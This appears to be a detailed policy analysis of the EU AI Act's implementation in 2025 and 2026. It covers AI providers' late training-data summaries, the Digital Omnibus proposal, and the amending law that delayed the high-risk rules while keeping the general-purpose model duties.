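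The AI Office published the template for the summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before providers of new models had to use it. Such short notice would excuse a company for being late in August, but hardly in December. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, Google had released Gemini 3 and Mistral had released its third series of models. All three companies had published only a short description of their training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). Open Future, which campaigns for more open digital policy, suggested that the companies were delaying and waiting for someone else to publish first.

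Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched more widely in January 2026. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries. Elsewhere they found four, plus a Microsoft document on its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not claim to be a summary. They graded each one on 242 points covering how much it disclosed and how useful the information would be to someone such as a copyright holder.

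| Model | Developer | Grade for transparency | Grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades are not legal findings, and they are somewhat strict, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted the template's optional fields as mandatory. But they make it hard to believe that the task was too difficult. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration project, produced a decent summary while the richest developers in the world had none. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that January that they were still working to understand the requirements. The Commission itself was questioning whether leading companies complied, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

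*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) links the missing summaries to the lack of enforcement powers. It also says the missing summaries cast doubt on the companies' commitment to the Code. The second claim is weaker because the summary has its own template, separate from the Code's three chapters. A signatory that failed to publish a summary was more clearly breaking the Act than the Code.

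The dates on the summaries that followed support the researchers' first claim. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, but the first version of its training summary is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months later and three days before the Commission could impose fines. The first version for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). The delay disappeared once fines were possible, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September 2026, around the time of the model's release.

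Other companies also published late. In July 2026, Maynard (2026), a blogger who compares the summaries, had entries for only 11 models from nine providers, including xAI's first. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39, including some from Google, Anthropic and Mistral. The lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, estimated that about 20 models still lacked a summary, not counting those with the 2027 deadline. It called this estimate preliminary. It may have missed some summaries, since it found others almost by accident on pages far from the rest of the model's documentation. It found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

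Most of the new summaries were also poor. The average grades were around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Under the template, providers should list the most relevant website domains they crawled, but the lab found no provider that named specific sites. OpenAI's answer for GPT-5.2, which is typical, lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites". A newspaper would learn almost nothing from this about whether OpenAI had used its articles.

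The year worked much like a pause for the training summaries, because most of the large developers did nothing visible until fines were close and then did the minimum.

### What happened to the systemic-risk duties

A company could neglect its training summary and still take the systemic-risk duties seriously. The summary offers a developer little benefit and some legal risk, because it can help copyright holders who want to sue. But developers have their own reasons to do some of what the systemic-risk duties require, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities and protecting it from theft.

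It is much harder to find out whether they did, because providers send their notifications and risk reports to the AI Office, not to the public. The European Commission says that the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" with providers were meant to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. But it does not say how many models they have notified, or give an example of a change a company made after a dialogue. The Commission is also describing its own work, so this is fairly weak evidence. Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can at least see which models it has classified.

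Published safety frameworks are also weak evidence that the Act had any effect. As Caroli and Uuk argued when they opposed the pause, many developers already had one before the duties applied. Later changes are hard to attribute, because a developer that revised its framework after August 2025 could have been responding to the Code or to SB 53, a California law on the transparency of frontier AI. METR used both for its sample framework, though it relied mainly on the Code.

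The Code probably had more effect on practices that were less common beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as starting to make outside assessments of AI companies more consistent. A company that expects the AI Office to read its model reports, and knows the Office will gain enforcement powers in a few months, also has some reason to write them carefully. The systemic-risk duties therefore probably changed some behaviour during the year, though nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can say how much.

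The year without fines also ended differently from a real pause. A pause would have removed the duties for models released while it lasted, but providers of new models released in 2025 or early 2026 had to meet all the duties by 2 August 2026 or risk a fine. Under the two-year pause that the company heads wanted, OpenAI would not have had to publish a training summary for GPT-5.2 that summer, and would have had little reason to publish the one it did on 30 July.

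## The November 2025 proposal to delay the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025, three and a half months after the model duties began to apply, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules would start up to 16 months later than planned, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The proposal, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the dates for the model duties. It was part of a package that would also amend EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity.

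The company heads who wrote in July had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. The Commission proposed delaying only the high-risk rules, by at most 16 months.

### Who asked for what that autumn

After August, the most prominent call for a delay came from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had influenced the Commission's agenda. In a speech in Brussels on 16 September, he called the AI Act a source of uncertainty (*Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi, 2025). He said the bans had taken effect without major complications and the codes and guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". He wanted to pause only the next stage, on high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks".

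Draghi did not say how long this pause should last. The drawbacks of rules are hard to learn before anyone has to follow them, so a pause on his terms could have lasted indefinitely. He also said enforcement should rely on "ex post assessment", judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. That fits badly with the systemic-risk duties, which require providers to look for dangers before any harm occurs. But he did not ask the Commission to delay or repeal those duties.

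Talks in the EU about delaying the Act were already under way when Draghi spoke, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*. On the day of the speech, the Commission opened a four-week call for evidence on simplifying its digital rules, which drew 513 responses. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), dated 14 October, the last day of the call, argued on behalf of European AI startups and smaller companies. EAIF considered the Act's whole timetable too ambitious, but its main example was the high-risk standards, which it thought unlikely to be fully available in time.

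France and Germany had argued for a higher compute threshold for systemic risk, which would have freed some developers from the systemic-risk duties without changing any deadlines. In June, Germany had also been open to longer deadlines because the standards were late, a reason that applies mainly to the high-risk rules. In October, the EU's governments called for more simplification, "including on digital", but the passage the Commission later quoted did not mention the AI Act.

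Public accounts don't establish that the United States asked for a delay to the model duties, though it may well have wanted one, since American developers would have gained a great deal. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times story in the Irish Times, quotes a senior EU official as saying that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. The official did not say which duties they had discussed. EU officials feared that Trump might start a trade war or cut off intelligence and weapons for Ukraine.

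### The leaked drafts

By early November journalists and lawyers had a draft of the proposal. Agence Europe's *With its ‘Digital Omnibus’, Commission wants to reopen GDPR* describes a working version dated 31 October. The press agreed that the draft contained a one-year "grace period" but disagreed about who would benefit.

The Financial Times reported that the grace period was for companies that broke the rules on the highest-risk uses of AI. PYMNTS's *European Commission Considering Delaying Full Implementation of AI Act by a Year* (2025), summarising the Financial Times, described the grace period as being for "the most advanced AI models", which readers would naturally have taken to mean models with systemic risk.

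The law firm CMS described the relief more precisely in *LEAKED* (2025), as applying to watermarking under Article 50(2), which requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-detectable form. Providers with products already on the market would have had an extra year to add the marks, and fines would have started on 2 August 2027. Article 50(2) is a transparency rule, separate from the high-risk rules and the systemic-risk duties.

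Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), published on 10 November, reported that the draft did not move the dates of the AI rules. If so, the Commission added the high-risk delay less than three weeks before presenting the text, possibly in the last nine days. By then, a spokesperson had already told the Financial Times that talks continued on delaying "targeted parts of the AI Act", and the Commission had confirmed that "a reflection" was still going on, according to The Express Tribune's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025).

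Other parts of the leak appeared in the final proposal, including an exemption reported in The Star's *Big Tech may win reprieve as EU mulls easing AI rules* (2025). Companies would not have to register certain systems in the EU's high-risk database if they used them only for narrow or procedural tasks.

### Start dates that depended on the standards

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would apply six months after that decision to systems in the sensitive areas of Annex III, such as hiring, and twelve months after it to AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as medical devices.

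The Commission also proposed that the rules apply no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, even if it adopted a decision late or not at all.

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the support was ready, the maker of a CV sorter would have had to comply from 1 June 2027, ten months later than under the original Act. The maker of a medical device with high-risk AI would have had to comply from 1 December 2027, only four months later than under the original Act. The table compares this with a later decision and with no decision.

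| Assumed date of the Commission's decision | Annex III rules apply from | Annex I rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If the decision had come on 1 July 2027, the six-month period for Annex III would have run until January 2028, so the December 2027 end date would have applied instead. The European Commission explained this in *AI Omnibus* (2025), its answers to questions from national governments. It called 2 June 2027 an important milestone because a later decision could not bring the December date forward. The equivalent date for Annex I was 2 August 2027.

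National governments also asked why the Commission had not just moved the dates. The Commission replied that the original timetable had not allowed enough time to prepare, and that the new mechanism would start the rules once companies had tools that offered legal certainty. A fixed date can turn out to be too early, as August 2026 had, or later than necessary.

But the mechanism gave the Commission a good deal of discretion. Under recital 22, the supporting measures "may include" harmonised standards, the Commission's own guidelines, and common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission can adopt where standards are lacking. The Commission was already preparing guidelines to cover the most delayed standards. It could therefore have written the missing guidance itself and then judged it adequate.

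The Parliament and the Council would have had little control over the decision. They can block a delegated act, but the Commission argued that it did not need one because it would only confirm that the support existed, without amending or supplementing the law. In July its spokesperson had defended the deadlines by saying that they belonged to the co-legislators. Under the November proposal, the Commission could have started the high-risk rules before the end dates by its own decision, but it could not have postponed them past those dates.

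The proposal gave Annex I systems a year from the Commission's decision, but Annex III systems, whose original deadline was closest, got only six months. Virkkunen had said that same month that standards should be ready a year before the rules applied. Neither transition period was guaranteed, because the end dates would apply even if the decision came late or never came.

### Systems sold before the new dates

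The delay would have given some products a lasting exemption. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not cover a system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed to tie this cut-off to the new start dates. A company that launched a CV sorter in November 2027 might then never have had to make it comply, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

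The Commission added that selling one unit before the cut-off would exempt later units of the same type and model, so a manufacturer could go on selling identical devices for years. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities would still have to comply by 2 August 2030.

Older general-purpose models are treated more strictly. Providers that released a model before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 whether or not they change it. The kind of delay the company heads wanted for the model duties would have postponed compliance. The delay to the high-risk rules did that too, but it also increased the number of products that might never have to comply.

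The delay would have affected other parts of the Act too. Until the high-risk chapter applies, no system legally counts as high-risk. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, could therefore formally apply from August 2026 but have no practical effect. The Commission confirmed this in its answers to governments.

### What changed for model providers

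The proposal barely touched the articles on general-purpose models, as the table shows.

| Provision | Subject | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 51 and 52 | The 10^25 presumption, classification and notification | No change |
| Articles 53 to 55 | Duties of model providers, including the systemic-risk duties | No change |
| Article 56 | Codes of practice | A change to paragraph 6 only, on how the Commission assesses and approves codes |
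| Article 101 | Fines for model providers | No change |
| Article 111 | Products already on the market | A new cut-off for high-risk systems and extra time for watermarking; no change to the August 2027 deadline for older models |
| Article 113 | Dates of application | Conditional dates for high-risk systems; no change to the date for model duties |

The Commission did not propose changing the start date for the model duties in Article 113. *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a comparison by the law firm William Fry, reproduces the existing article. The Commission also kept the general application date of 2 August 2026, so it would still gain its power to fine model providers on schedule.

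The proposal added the new high-risk dates in a separate point but did not delete the old point (c), which still set 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. Read literally, the amended article would have contained two start dates for the same rules, but the recitals make clear that the Commission meant the new ones to prevail.

The change to Article 56 would have removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" across the EU. This could have mattered to Meta, which had refused to sign the Code of Practice, because the Commission could no longer have extended the Code's effect beyond its signatories. The Commission said it wanted to adopt uniform conditions only where strictly necessary. Signatories would have lost nothing, because the Commission could still assess whether a code was adequate.

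The proposal would have given developers of large models some relief in their other role as providers of AI systems. Those with a generative product on the market before 2 August 2026 would have had until 2 February 2027 to add watermarks. The leaked draft had offered twice that six-month delay.

The Commission also wanted the AI Office to be the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, apart from those related to Annex I products. It gave the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. The AI Office would also have supervised AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that it needed the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for this work, 15 of whom it could redeploy from elsewhere, while national authorities would have needed 117. The plan covered the supervision of systems, so it did not promise more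 staff for the systemic-risk duties.

### Why the high-risk rules moved and the model duties stayed

In *Digital Omnibus* (2025), slides for national officials, the European Commission gave two main reasons for the delay: late standards caused legal uncertainty, and delays with national authorities made it harder to prepare. In its proposal, it added that the bodies needed for conformity assessments were also late, and claimed that these problems would raise compliance costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

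This applied less to model providers. They also lacked harmonised standards, but they had the Code of Practice as a stopgap (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). They also had a supervisor, since the Commission enforces the model duties itself. The Commission listed the Code among the measures that "build clarity" in its explanatory memorandum, but it did not say there or in the recitals why it had kept the dates for models. Attributing that decision to the contrast between the finished Code and the missing standards is therefore an inference, though it closely fits the Commission's own reasoning.

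The missing standards made compliance harder and more expensive, which is a reason for some delay, but they did not make it impossible. The Commission reminded governments in December that the standards were voluntary and that companies could meet the high-risk duties without them. People who opposed a pause in July had said the same about the Code.

The Commission was willing to change rules already in force, so the model duties were not safe from change simply because they already applied. It mentioned that they were "already applicable" but did not give this as a reason for leaving them alone. Companies had been required since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI, and the Commission proposed to replace this duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage such training. The Commission could also have postponed the fines for model providers, which it could not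 yet impose in November, without suspending any duty that companies were already performing.

The number and size of the companies affected may have influenced the Commission's decision to delay the high-risk rules but not the systemic-risk duties. The high-risk rules can bind small firms directly, while the systemic-risk duties fall on a few mostly large developers. The Commission stressed the costs to small businesses throughout the proposal and wanted to extend some of their privileges to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small firm. It expected the whole proposal to save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. But it did not cite the number of companies affected as a reason for the decision, and the delay also covered large companies, although the Commission could have limited it to small firms if the burden on them had been the main concern.

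Another possible reason is that politicians wanted to keep oversight of the most powerful models. Members of the Parliament had fought to keep the Code strong, and researchers including Geoffrey Hinton had called for more staff at the AI Office. The Commission's plan to extend the Office's responsibilities also suggests that it did not want weaker supervision of the large developers. However, the Commission justified the plan by citing the need for consistent decisions and the shortage of technical experts, not the dangers of frontier models. France and Germany also wanted the systemic-risk duties to cover fewer models. The duties had enough support to be kept, but the documents do not show that this is why the Commission left their dates unchanged.

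The explanation with the least evidence is that the Commission did not want to appear to give in to Washington. This is plausible, because most of the largest model developers are American, and delaying their duties would have looked like a concession to Trump. But fear of retaliation would also have given the Commission a motive to make that concession. An EU official had also said openly that the two sides were discussing the Act, which would be surprising if the priority was to look independent. The Commission's spokesperson told the Financial Times only that it remained "fully behind the AI Act and its objectives".

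The finished Code probably explains most of the difference, partly because it had changed what people asked for. Draghi and EAIF both focused on the high-risk rules, and Draghi cited the codes and guidelines as progress. A developer may have asked in private for the model duties to be delayed too, but could no longer give the missing Code as a reason.

### Complaints from both directions

Some in the technology industry thought the proposal did too little. CCIA Europe complained that it left the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold would have helped developers whose models were only slightly above it, but delaying the high-risk rules did not help them.

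CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* also criticised the conditional dates, warning that companies now faced "more uncertainty than clarity" because they did not know when the main duties would apply. CADE overstated the Commission's power to keep moving the deadlines, since the law would have fixed the end dates, but companies did face uncertainty. In December 2025 the maker of a CV sorter had to plan for the duties to start in August 2026 if the proposal failed, in December 2027 if the standards remained late, or on any date in between if the Commission's decision triggered them sooner. The Commission answered that the end dates offered predictability and promised to report on the progress of the standards.

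Privacy advocates feared an erosion of digital rights, according to Al Jazeera's *EU moves to ease AI, privacy rules amid pressure from Big Tech* (2025). Critics had reacted strongly to the leaked drafts a week earlier, O'Shea reported in *EC accused of bowing to US pressure on AI Act amendments* (2025). Not all of this anger was about the AI Act, because the wider package also changed the EU's data protection law. But the delay to the high-risk rules was close to what Amnesty International and other rights groups had warned against in July, when they wrote that simplification could be used to weaken the Act.

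The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also had concerns about the delay. According to a summary on Mondaq, they cited how fast AI was developing and asked the EU institutions to keep the original dates where possible, for example for the transparency rules. They also wanted companies to remain responsible for their staff's AI literacy.

The July signatories had asked for an impact assessment before any change to the Act. The Commission did not carry one out, saying that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could "meaningfully" test and compare. It did publish a staff paper on costs and savings. Its reasoning is hard to accept for the delay itself, because less than a month later it explained to governments why it had preferred a conditional start to fixed new dates. An impact assessment could have compared those two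 options. It could also have estimated how many high-risk systems would reach the market before the new cut-off and so be exempt for as long as their designs stayed the same.

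## The 2026 negotiations and the final amending law

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the high-risk rules became law on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It kept the original date for the model duties and changed only one paragraph across the six articles on general-purpose models.

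| Date in 2026 | Step | Votes for, against and abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | The Council adopts its negotiating position | – |
| 18 March | Two Parliament committees approve a draft position | 101, 9, 8 |
| 26 March | The full Parliament adopts its position | 569, 45, 23 |
| 7 May | The two institutions reach a provisional agreement | – |
| 2 June | The committees approve the agreement | 93, 4, 15 |
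| 16 June | The full Parliament adopts the law | 423, 57, 174 |
| 29 June | The Council adopts the law | – |
| 8 July | The presidents of both institutions sign it | – |
| 24 July | Publication | – |
| 27 July | Entry into force | – |

The process took 250 days from the Commission's proposal, compared with 50 and 71 days for the two stop-the-clock laws of 2025. Those laws dealt mainly with dates, while Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, so there was far more to negotiate. EU laws normally enter into force 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August. The co-legislators shortened this to three days because the old deadline was close.

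### How the two institutions reached their positions

Denmark, which chaired the Council when the proposal arrived, asked governments in a paper (Council of the EU, 2025) whether they agreed that the Act's timelines needed extending and which mechanism they preferred for high-risk systems. The first question was broad enough for governments to request more time on models too. Fourteen governments had replied by early December, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus and Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2025).

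Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January and sent out a second compromise text on 18 February. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the reactions of 21 governments, and time was a common worry among them. Spain wanted to add a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to hold up the law, and Finland warned that new prohibitions would push adoption "ever closer to the start of August 2026". The final law included the ban, and its adoption did slip closer to August, as Finland had warned.

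Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara led the negotiations for the European Parliament, as its committee report shows. In 2025, both had been open to some delay. Their committees backed the draft by a large majority, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*.

Before the March plenary vote, the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) group proposed exempting internal AI systems that companies use for essential business operations, according to ERTICO, a transport technology partnership. The final law contains no such exemption. The group had supported the committee text but warned that it fell short on competitiveness, according to its *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*.

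### Why fixed dates replaced conditional ones

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or by a fixed date for each group of systems at the latest. The co-legislators kept only the fixed dates, so Annex III systems must comply from 2 December 2027 and Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

The main reason for fixed deadlines was legal certainty. Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions "essential" in its February comments, and Denmark agreed with the Presidency's proposal to set definitive deadlines. The Parliament also chose fixed dates to give companies predictability, according to SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reports that the timing had been a sensitive issue among governments. It describes the delayed rules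 as covering "high-risk AI models", a category that does not exist in the Act.

Not everyone in industry wanted this change. The German AI association KIBV (2026) had welcomed the conditional start in March, and a company might prefer rules that begin only when the guidance exists. But companies lost very little protection against late standards, because the latest dates in the Commission's version would have applied even if the guidance never came. They also gained the longest delay the Commission had offered, without the risk that it would start the rules early.

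Because the dates are fixed, the rules will start even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another amending law. Recital 40 of the new law therefore calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time". Denmark had asked for a firmer requirement that guidance be ready at least six months before the rules apply. The co-legislators set some deadlines, but they are uneven. Guidelines on how the Act fits with product law are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the Annex I rules start. A template for monitoring systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III date.

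The other weakness is that products sold before the rules begin can stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The co-legislators kept this exemption, which was also in the lead negotiators' package of 11 March published by Table.Briefings (2026). Under a conditional start, a company might have had only six months' notice of the cut-off. Companies have known the fixed date since July 2026, so they can plan to launch in November 2027, before the rules begin.

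### The stalled talks and the May agreement

The two institutions aimed to agree by 28 April, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), but missed that target. heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reported that observers were expecting a stalemate until negotiators returned surprisingly quickly the following week. Member states' ambassadors met on Wednesday 6 May to agree a new mandate, and the negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May.

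The most likely cause of the April failure is the overlap between the AI Act and product safety law, although this is an inference from the successive texts. The Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), from 5 March, would have amended only the AI Act and a law on civil aviation. The final law also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation. It removes machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, and instead requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

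The co-legislators made a related concession for other regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching requirements in the AI Act. In March the Council had asked the Commission for guidance to help companies, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Taking a whole category of products out of the direct rules goes much further, and such a large change so late in the process was probably needed in part to reach a deal. Nothing in the final text indicates that the model duties were in dispute.

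Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) reported that the committees approved the agreement easily. Support in the full Parliament was weaker than in March, with 146 fewer votes in favour, 151 more abstentions and only 12 more votes against, judging by the totals in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Some of the abstentions may have come from members who thought the law did too little for business, but the totals alone cannot show that.

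### The chief executives' article

As the talks resumed in May, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published a joint article in several European newspapers. According to Sterling (2026), in *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules*, they complained that Europe was "still debating regulation" more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, while others had moved on to using AI in robotics and physical systems. They also wanted a stronger industrial policy and merger rules that would let European companies grow. In Ericsson's version, *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, they blamed Europe for "a crisis largely of our own making".

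At least three of the seven companies had also backed the July 2025 letter, since they are named in the headline of OODA Loop's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral ask EU to delay start of AI Act rules*. Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed both the letter and the new article. The article was much broader than the letter, which had called for a pause of a specific length. It presented AI regulation as one obstacle among several, alongside fragmented markets and subsidised foreign rivals.

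The article probably had little effect on the high-risk dates, because both institutions had settled on fixed ones in March. It may have added to the pressure for a quick agreement and for the concession on machinery, which suits an industrial company such as Siemens. The signatories had met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen before publication. According to The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*, they then formed European Tech Creators, a standing lobby group with direct access to her, which drew criticism that companies were too close to policymakers.

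### Attempts to change the model rules

In 2025 the company heads openly asked for a pause in the model duties, but it is hard to find anyone making that request in the 2026 negotiations. Addleshaw Goddard's list of the key points in the two negotiating positions has seven headings: high-risk deadlines, the grace period for transparency, sensitive data, registration, AI literacy, the ban on explicit deepfakes, and the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities. The list would surely have included a proposal to postpone the systemic-risk duties, though it might have left out a minor amendment on models.

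The clearest pressure came from outside the EU institutions and concerned the content of the rules. CCIA Europe wanted a higher compute threshold and changes to the "extraterritoriality of copyright provisions", according to Euronews. The quoted phrase probably refers to the Act's expectation that providers respect EU copyright law even when they train a model elsewhere, which matters a great deal to American developers. The final law changes neither the threshold nor the copyright provisions.

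Article 113(b) sets the date for the model duties and the date by which governments had to organise their national supervision, which many missed. Germany suggested extending the governments' deadline or temporarily holding off infringement proceedings against them, and Ireland asked the other governments to consider the suggestion. Neither option would have helped model developers, whom the Commission supervises. The final law leaves Article 113(b) unchanged.

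European industry groups concentrated on the high-risk rules. The technology association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wrote in *AI omnibus* that the need to delay them was widely acknowledged. It wanted more thorough simplification and complained that the Commission had bundled the urgent delay with modest amendments, which gave the co-legislators a strong incentive to move quickly. The complaint is partly fair, because negotiators with an August deadline had little time to rethink the Act, but a law that changed only the dates would not have simplified the rules.

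KIBV had welcomed four changes in the Commission's proposal, but the final law kept only some of them. The co-legislators dropped the conditional start. The Commission had also wanted to abolish the duty to register systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules, but the co-legislators kept a simplified version. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they need not guarantee any particular level. The law does widen the use of regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision.

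The finished Code of Practice is probably only part of the reason the model rules attracted so little attention. The duties had already applied for months, and negotiators had reason to leave old compromises alone. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations, which had included the rules on general-purpose models. A company that only wanted a higher threshold did not need the Omnibus, because the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act.

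### What the law changed for model developers

The rules on general-purpose models are in Chapter V of the Act, Articles 51 to 56. The amending law replaces only one provision in that chapter, Article 56(6) on codes of practice. As the Commission had proposed, the new text removes its power to give a code general validity. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publish the result.

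The reason given in Recital 41 is that codes have only limited legal effect, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. Little changes for signatories of the 2025 Code, who can still rely on it.

No amendment changes the systemic-risk duties, their start date, the 10^25 presumption, the fines for model providers in Article 101, or the August 2027 deadline for older models. The Commission's enforcement powers still began on 2 August 2026.

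Several changes outside Chapter V do affect companies that develop models:

- Article 4a lets providers of any AI model process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. Most governments had resisted a looser version, and only Sweden supported the Commission's original wording without reservation.
- Article 25(4) now expressly names AI models among the things a supplier may provide for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's maker must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine.
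- Developers with a generative system on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark its output as AI-generated. The Commission had proposed February 2027.
- From the same day in December, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose image generator can fall under the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

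The second change could help a software firm that builds a CV sorter on another company's language model. The Act already required the model's developer to give the firm certain information. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm can also insist on a written agreement about technical access. An open-source licence does not exempt the developer of a general-purpose model from this requirement.

For some large developers, the last two items made the law stricter than the Commission had proposed. Agence Europe connects the ban on intimate images with a scandal over xAI's Grok. The ban, unlike most of the systemic-risk duties, requires a particular safety measure, because a provider must reliably prevent one kind of output or keep its system off the market.

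### The AI Office and systems built on a company's own model

As the Commission had proposed, the AI Office becomes the only supervisor of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and of many systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also makes the underlying model. The co-legislators extended this to systems whose underlying model is developed by another company in the same corporate group. Otherwise, a group might have avoided the AI Office by putting its chatbot in a separate subsidiary.

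Governments kept their own authorities responsible for AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. National authorities also remain responsible for companies that only use someone else's system. The Commission had assured governments, in slides the Council of the EU circulated, that the resources they had already committed would not be wasted.

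For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand documents, enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff and order access to the system. It can accept binding commitments from a company instead of pursuing a case. If a company refuses to cooperate or to carry out a decision, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

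These powers concern systems, while the powers to enforce the model duties come from other articles that the amending law does not change. The AI Office may use information from a system investigation only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but the Regulation includes the model duties, so an inspection of a company's chatbot could produce evidence about how the company tested the underlying model. For now, such inspections will mostly concern the bans and transparency rules, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

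The new Article 64(3) entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", and a recital calls for permanent staff with technical expertise. But the provision is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure and does not specify how many staff the office should have.

### What the July 2025 letter achieved

The table compares the letter of 3 July 2025 with the final law. The letter did not mention the Annex I date separately, so the row for that date is based on the assumption that the letter's two-year pause would have covered those systems too.

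| Subject | What the company heads wanted | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems under Annex III | Two more years, to August 2028 | 16 more months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | Two more years, to August 2029 | One more year, to 2 August 2028; machinery moves to separate rules |
| Duties for all new general-purpose models | Two more years, to August 2027 | No delay; the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 |
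| Systemic-risk duties | The same two-year delay | No delay and no change to the duties |
| The 10^25 presumption | No specific request | No change |
| Simpler rules for high-risk systems | Simplification during the pause | Less overlap with product law, and lighter paperwork for small and medium-sized firms |
| Simpler rules for models | Simplification during the pause | No change to the duties; one amended paragraph on codes of practice |

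The company heads waited a year but got most of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems. They got no delay to the model duties, but this directly affected only a few of their companies, such as Mistral.

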